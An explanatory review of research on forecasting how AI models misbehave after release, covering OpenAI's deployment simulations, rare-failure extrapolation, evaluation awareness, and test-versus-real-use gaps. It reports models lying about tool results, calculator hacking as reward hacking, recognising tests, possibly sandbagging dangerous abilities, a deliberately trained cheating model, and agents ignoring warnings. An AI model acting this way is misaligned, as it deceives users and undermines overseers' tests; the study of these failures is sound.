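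The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes to users, such as harassment, unsafe advice about self-harm, or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or stating as fact something the model's own reasoning indicates is untrue. Most are rare, with rates in GPT-5.4's traffic ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

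The team compared the simulation with two easier baselines to see whether it was worth the extra effort. One was Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards. It consists of real users' messages that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 categories.

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts about violence, but the rate in real traffic was about 14 per 100,000, more than a thousand times lower. To convert test scores into production rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and rates of the three earlier models. Each line is based on only three points, so the forecasts are fragile.

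The other baseline, called the previous-rate baseline, assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the one it replaces. It uses only signals from deployment, so it requires no test of the new model. Those signals measure how models behave rather than what users think of them.

### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

In 13 cases, the rate of a category that Challenging Prompts covers changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's one error was predicting that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

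Part of this gap comes from the extremism prompts, which account for three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts. No model gave an unsafe answer to them, so the test predicted no change each time, while the small amount of extremist content in real traffic rose, fell and rose again. A test on which every model gets a perfect score cannot predict such changes. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

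For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. Neither was much better than a coin toss, although mistakes about small changes matter less.

Only four of the 13 larger changes came with the release of GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. For the other nine, the researchers simulated the release of models that were already in use.

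The simulation also forecast rates. Across 60 pairings of category and model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

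### The previous model's rate was as good a guide

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because the categories differ so much in frequency. Any forecaster who knows that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

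The formal comparison came out the same way. The researchers scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed the forecast. If the grader marks K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower (better) score than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

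These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
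| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It lost about as much accuracy on fabricated facts as it gained there, because it forecast less than half the old rate and the actual rate rose. Neither method predicted a large rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance.

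Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the draw. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so GPT-5.2's rate was already a good forecast. The simulation also has a fixed bias, which matters most where rates changed little. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight.

That result is encouraging, but it covers only the cases in which assuming no change is bound to do badly, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Still, the previous rate can't reveal a change, and warning of a change is what a developer most needs from a test. Developers could sensibly start from the old rate and investigate when the simulation differs greatly from it.

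The old rate also changes over time. In the median category, a single model's rate varied more over the weeks of its deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The cause is unclear, because OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during that time. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations may be the best to replay.

The result is mixed for the dispute over tests and user feedback. A simple record of past misbehaviour predicted as well overall as an elaborate test. But a developer gets that record by having a grader read a large sample of conversations. The study did not examine ratings, complaints or retention, so it gives no evidence that they predict misbehaviour.

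### The miss on calculator hacking

The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. A user who sees the search may believe that the answer comes from a source. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking.

Calculator hacking was also the simulation's best result in discovering new misbehaviour. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, their automated audit identified calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

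For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the prediction implied a fall of about 85%, when the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. That gap explained most of the error for calculator hacking and for most of the other large misses. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it.

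A developer can run the same check on its current model before releasing the next one, to learn which categories the simulation handles badly. Here, the check would probably have shown that the low figure for calculator hacking was not very reliable.

The environment matters even more for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast, so they had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent.

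A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers gave the second model the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. This shows that the simulation looked realistic to one model. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, most of them worse than GPT-5.4's rates, but it does not compare them with the model's behaviour in later use.

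### When the team made its forecasts

Preregistration means recording forecasts and scoring rules before seeing the outcome, so that researchers can't adjust either to suit the result. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the relevant production data until the next day.

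After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the previous-rate baseline. The team corrected both errors and published the results for each stage.

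| Stage | Simulation against the previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrections made after the team saw the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

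The team's forecasts made entirely before release did not reliably beat either baseline. The final win over Challenging Prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it is not confirmatory because they corrected the inputs after seeing the results. With only nine categories, the comparison was unlikely to detect anything but a large difference.

The paper discloses all this, but readers of the coverage may have got a more favourable impression. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the simulation did better than both baselines where rates had changed a lot, but did not mention the null result across all 20 categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* likewise reported the 92% and 54% success rates in predicting direction (12 and seven of 13 cases) but omitted the comparison that the simulation did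 not win.

### One company's data and one company's grader

OpenAI built the models, supplied the conversations, ran the simulation and judged the results. Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private. Preregistration limits some kinds of bias, but it can't show whether the grader was right.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model in the same series as those it judged. OpenAI had validated the grading instructions for earlier system cards. But the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a type of misbehaviour that it systematically overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study can show that the grader flags about as many replies after release as before, which is weaker than showing that the model does as much harm as expected.

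The grader also relied on the models' written reasoning to detect several kinds of deception. If later models write reasoning that is harder to follow or learn to hide their intentions, these measurements will become less reliable both before and after release.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The team also tested whether people without access to ChatGPT's logs could use the method. They replaced the private conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The people in those conversations had agreed to have them published in return for free access to two older OpenAI models.

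The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent private data and 2.44 with WildChat. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deception-related categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

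Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the WildChat test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories involving agents and tools than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

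Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two sets of results ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chat and invented scenarios may both reveal a general tendency to behave safely, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from release dates, and they warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

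An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare companies on equal terms and to find large differences between models. WildChat is too imprecise for most decisions about consecutive model versions, whose misbehaviour rates often differ by less than a factor of 1.5. The production data used to validate the method also came only from OpenAI, whose older models wrote the replies in WildChat. Other companies would have to check WildChat forecasts against their own traffic before auditors could rely on them as much as they can for OpenAI's models.

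### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the risk of failures that never appear in a test.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Testers normally sample one reply and record the request as safe if the model refuses. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability", which shows how likely a dangerous answer was even when the sampled reply was a refusal.

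The method starts with the elicitation probability p of each request in a test set. It converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and is easier to extrapolate. The researchers then take the ten highest scores and look at the share of requests, S(ψ), that score higher still. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end:

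log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Once they have fitted a and b, they can extend the line to the score that only one request in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

In practice, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter, it will be 5.2 for the worst request in 10,000 and 3.9 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A developer who saw no failures in a test of 1,000 requests could therefore expect users to find one among 100,000 that works about one time in 50.

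Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

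The researchers made these forecasts from requests written by an AI model and checked them on other requests from the same source, not on real traffic. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although the model being tested could have given the same information in many other words. The researchers chose this shortcut because sampling thousands of replies to each request takes a lot of computation.

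In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

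Their experiments also show that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave its single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. Llama seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, after which Qwen seemed safer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, innocent rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

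Angell and colleagues used estimates for many paraphrases to forecast the worst risk among paraphrases they had held back. But they tested only small models that do not reason before answering. The method also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside auditor can't apply it to ChatGPT or Claude. Rare-event analysis of language models is "still in its infancy", according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

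### New abilities, new uses and the rarest failures

All these forecasts depend on the future resembling the sample. Williams and colleagues studied four successive models that people used in broadly similar ways, and they warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a new version can manage a bank account, conversations with a version that couldn't will contain few requests to do so. Replaying them would reveal almost nothing about how often the new model sends money to the wrong person.

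People also change how they use a model once they learn what it can do, and attackers change their requests when old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues did not test their method under these changes. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, using live requests. A developer could then update its estimates as use changes, but only after some users had been exposed to the new risks.

The rarest failures are hard to predict even when nothing changes after testing, because a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Extrapolation can predict rarer failures if the model shows some sign of the danger in the test, such as a small but measurable chance of a harmful answer. It cannot predict a failure that depends on a circumstance missing from every test request. For such risks, Williams and colleagues recommend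 continuing red-teaming and other tests that deliberately look for them.

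## The same model in tests and in real use

A forecast can be wrong because users change what they ask for, even if the model behaves as before. Some studies reduce that uncertainty by comparing one model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in similar real work. Others check the same piece of work with an automated test and with the people who would have to use it.

### How often a model can recognise a test

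If a model can tell tests from real use, its good behaviour in tests might not continue after release. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

The first measure, evaluation detection, is how well a model can distinguish tests from ordinary traffic when prompted to. A separate run of GPT-5.2 received a full GPT-5.2 transcript and had to classify it as one or the other.

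The second is voiced awareness. A monitor read the model's written reasoning and flagged any place where the model explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested.

The third, metagaming, is broader. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI applied it to any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. A model that follows a rule only because a monitor might detect a violation is metagaming, even if its reasoning reaches no conclusion about whether it is in a test.

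| Source of the transcripts | Recognised as a test when asked | Voiced awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
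| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The first two rows are each based on more than 200,000 transcripts, and the others are each based on about 360 to 10,000. The tests for scheming and reward hacking are alignment tests, and the last four rows cover tests of ability.

The detector mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests seemed to come mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

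If a model behaved well only when it thought a conversation was a test, and it had GPT-5.2's detection rates, it would score nearly perfectly in testing and then misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. This is the worst case, and nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The detector also had an advantage over a model doing ordinary tasks, because the researchers had asked it to look for tests.

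Other models can also tell when they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues that scored models on this ability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. Chat was harder. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and human reviewers scored 0.81.

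Voiced awareness, when a model says it may be in a test, is easier to measure in a model at work but harder to interpret. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker recalled that Claude Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. Later, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found voiced awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The lower rate could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or wrote about them less. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitors will systematically miss awareness that a model acts on without mentioning it. Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails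 as models grow more capable*.

How well a test represents real use also depends on which clues reveal that it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses real coding sessions of the institute's staff to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. If a model treats an odd task as a likely test, and real users set the same odd tasks, it will do the same after release, so the test will still be representative. A fake file system has no counterpart in real use, so a test that it gives away is less representative.

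### Why a model may behave worse when it recognises a test

A model sometimes behaves better when its input suggests that it is being tested. *WARP* examined six models on four benchmarks for web-browsing agents, in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. On one benchmark, DoomArena, adding an explicit sign of a test lowered the share of successful attacks by 10.9 percentage points, while adding text of the same length without that sign did not.

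But a model that recognises a test may still misjudge what the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test but concludes that passing means following every instruction, including dangerous ones it should refuse.

OpenAI found while training o3, an earlier reasoning model, that a model's awareness of being tested can rise without its behaviour improving. During a stage of training aimed only at improving abilities, the rate at which the model voiced this awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of those tests, the model fills in a private survey that will decide whether it gets extra powers, and then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse if the answers seem too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned about more possible forms of oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated and ended close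 to where it started.

A model's behavior may depend more on the purpose it attributes to a test than on whether it recognizes the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated cases where Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first group. A researcher who counted both as evaluation awareness would miss that difference.

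*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme example that Anthropic produced on purpose. In an August 2026 experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A test that resembled an exam would have made this model look more dangerous than it was with ordinary users, although a user who mentioned grading might have set off the same behaviour.

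A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report says a model might hide a dangerous ability during testing to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would then be falsely reassuring.

### Agents that respected warnings more often in real work

A coding agent sometimes meets a warning or restriction partway through a task and has to decide whether to continue. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled this decision in a safety test and in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers searched the records for decisions that depended on a distinction comparable to those in the test, then subtracted the success rate in one setting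 from the rate in the other.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the study. The models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. A developer who took the test scores literally would have expected agents to ignore warnings more often than they did in real use.

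Even the lower range for real use is far above the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT. The studies covered different models and products, but the choice of cases probably matters too. Hsu and Arnesen selected moments when an agent had to make a safety-relevant decision, and such moments may look like tests wherever they occur.

The models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

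This mistake could lead to bad behaviour. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and finds a note that says one folder is still in use. An agent that takes the note for a colleague's warning will leave the folder alone, while one that takes it for an attacker's trick may delete the folder, though both may be trying to behave safely.

Those success rates alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, since a model already inclined to ignore a warning might have explained it away as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

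The experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its test score, but weaker evidence of how much of the gap this explains. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge, and real warnings may be easier to obey. OpenAI designs its fixed tests to bring out known kinds of misbehaviour, so some are likely to be harder than the average situation in real use.

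In December 2026, OpenAI described the result as a gap in models with high metagaming rates, and added that models with better test scores still tended to respect warnings more often in production. The test therefore helped compare models even though its percentages were wrong. But with only six models, one or two could create or hide such a pattern, and it may only reflect newer models doing better at everything.

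OpenAI had reported something similar in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had turned failures from internal use of a long-running agent into new tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This supports building tests from real incidents, but OpenAI made other changes to the system at the same time, including adding a monitor that could pause a session.

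### The same questions from 800 users

A test can also mislead when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "eval-deployment mismatch" and gives the example of a realistic test that puts a model in one cybersecurity job when its developer will use it in another.

Memory is a common source of mismatch between tests and real use. Most benchmarks send each question to a model that has no information about the person asking, but a commercial chatbot may draw on earlier conversations or the user's search history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo measured the difference in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in the researchers' questions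 and sent back the answers.

For the offline half of the comparison, the researchers repeatedly asked the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions with no account or history. Of the 13 questions, nine asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Two came from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and two from the moral-judgement benchmark ETHICS.

On all nine recommendation questions, the answers varied more among real users than offline. When the researchers asked the model offline to recommend companies, it listed Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In users' accounts, it listed them 35% and 37% of the time. On one of the MMLU questions, which were about college medicine, users received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared offline.

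Users may want more varied recommendations, and a different choice of film is not a safety failure. Varying answers to a medical question with one correct answer are more worrying. However, the researchers deliberately chose benchmark questions whose answers already varied offline, so we can't tell from the two medical questions how often personal history makes a chatbot wrong. The models are also old, and participants pasted in the researchers' questions instead of asking their own. The study did not test harmful requests.

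Wang and colleagues also simulated users, either by putting a stranger's past conversation before each question or by giving the model a description of the person asking. They tested each version with ten simulated users on 514 MMLU questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any offline run. On 23% of the questions, adding a past conversation led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that it had not given in ten offline attempts.

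The researchers concluded that this variation was large enough to completely reorder a leaderboard on which the top two models were 0.6 points apart and the first and fifth 3.7 points apart. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because they compared the spread of scores within each of two models with the gaps between other models. If personal history lowered every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Testing this would require giving the same simulated users to every model on the leaderboard.

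Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones, but they can be unrealistic. Those with past conversations produced less variety in recommendations than real accounts did, while those with descriptions of the user tended to produce more. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which evaluates a research assistant that adapts to its user, treats simulated users and AI judges as necessary but insufficient checks before a study with real people.

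### Code that passed its tests but not its reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared two ways of judging the same code changes. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, a model writes a change to the code and automated tests determine whether the change solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code would also read the change before accepting it.

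For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 proposed code changes (pull requests, or "PRs") written by five AI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change, and they judged it as they would in their normal work, except that they did not require new tests.

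The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' opinions are evidently a noisy measure too, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the original problem.

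These results fit the view of Bengio and colleagues that test scores tend to overstate usefulness, but they don't mean that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. SWE-bench Verified has other faults, which led Epoch AI to label it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

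The study also shows how a test can overstate progress between versions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many code changes went from failing the automated tests to passing them but having poor code quality. The automated score therefore improved, while the share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly moved. Across all five models, METR estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

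The maintainers' verdicts are a kind of user feedback, and here they contained information the tests lacked. But they came from experts who read the code line by line, not from customers who only ran the program.

### Ranking models and estimating how often they fail

The warnings study found that a safety test made agents look worse than they were in real work, while METR's review found that a coding test made them look better. There is therefore no general rule for converting a test score into a rate in real use, and a developer can't assume that agents will do better in real use than on a test just because the test is difficult.

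A test with the wrong percentages will still rank models correctly if the gap between test and production is the same for all of them. If the gap varies, it may not. With t for a model's success rate in the test and g for its gap, its success rate in production is t + g. Model A will do better than model B in production only if:

t(A) − t(B) > g(B) − g(A)

In the warnings study, the largest and smallest gaps were 27.2 points apart. A model that succeeded in 60% of test cases and had the smallest gap would respect about 70% of warnings in production, while a model that succeeded in 40% and had the largest gap would respect about 77%. These test scores are invented, and OpenAI's finding that models with better test scores tended to do better in production suggests that such reversals were not typical. But a lead of a few points in the test would be poor evidence that a new version is safer.

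A reliable ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two candidate models, but not for deciding how much monitoring to pay for or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a model ignores warnings in half its test cases and its agents meet 10,000 warnings a month. The test score implies 5,000 ignored warnings. The real number would be about 4,000 with the study's smallest gap between tests and real use, and about 1,300 with the largest.

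OpenAI has started to track the gap directly, according to Hsu and Arnesen. But a developer can calculate it only for models already in use. Applying an old model's gap to a new one assumes that the new model will recognise the test about as often, and guess its purpose about as well, as the old one did.

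## Randomised trials with users

How safe or useful an AI system is in deployment depends partly on whether its users ask the right question, understand the answer and act on it. Researchers can measure how people and the AI do together by running a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign people to use an AI system or not, or to use different versions of it. Apart from chance differences, the groups should then differ only in the AI. In some trials we can compare the outcomes with the model's test scores, and in others with what users believed about the AI.

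### The model alone and the model with a person

Most safety tests examine a model on its own, and any people involved usually just grade its answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that testers should measure what people can do with the model. They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. For harmful tasks, they summarise the result as an "uplift ratio":

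U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Testing the model alone shows whether participants contributed anything or only passed on its answers.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) made all three comparisons for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or to use any other source they liked.

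On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people who did not use the models.

The models had the medical knowledge, but users' decisions did not reflect much of it. A user can leave out an important symptom, or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Benchmarks of medical knowledge did not predict this problem. Conversations in which an AI model played the patient did not predict it either, which should concern developers who rely on simulated users.

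The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or ask more questions. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. But a developer who judged these three models by their scores when tested alone would have greatly overestimated how much the models would help the public.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Epoch AI complains that biological risk tests leave out the physical obstacles of laboratory work, which a trial in a real laboratory would include. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience took part in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

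The participants worked alone on tasks that together simulated how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

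The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people succeeded with the models and five succeeded without them, a result almost no one had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

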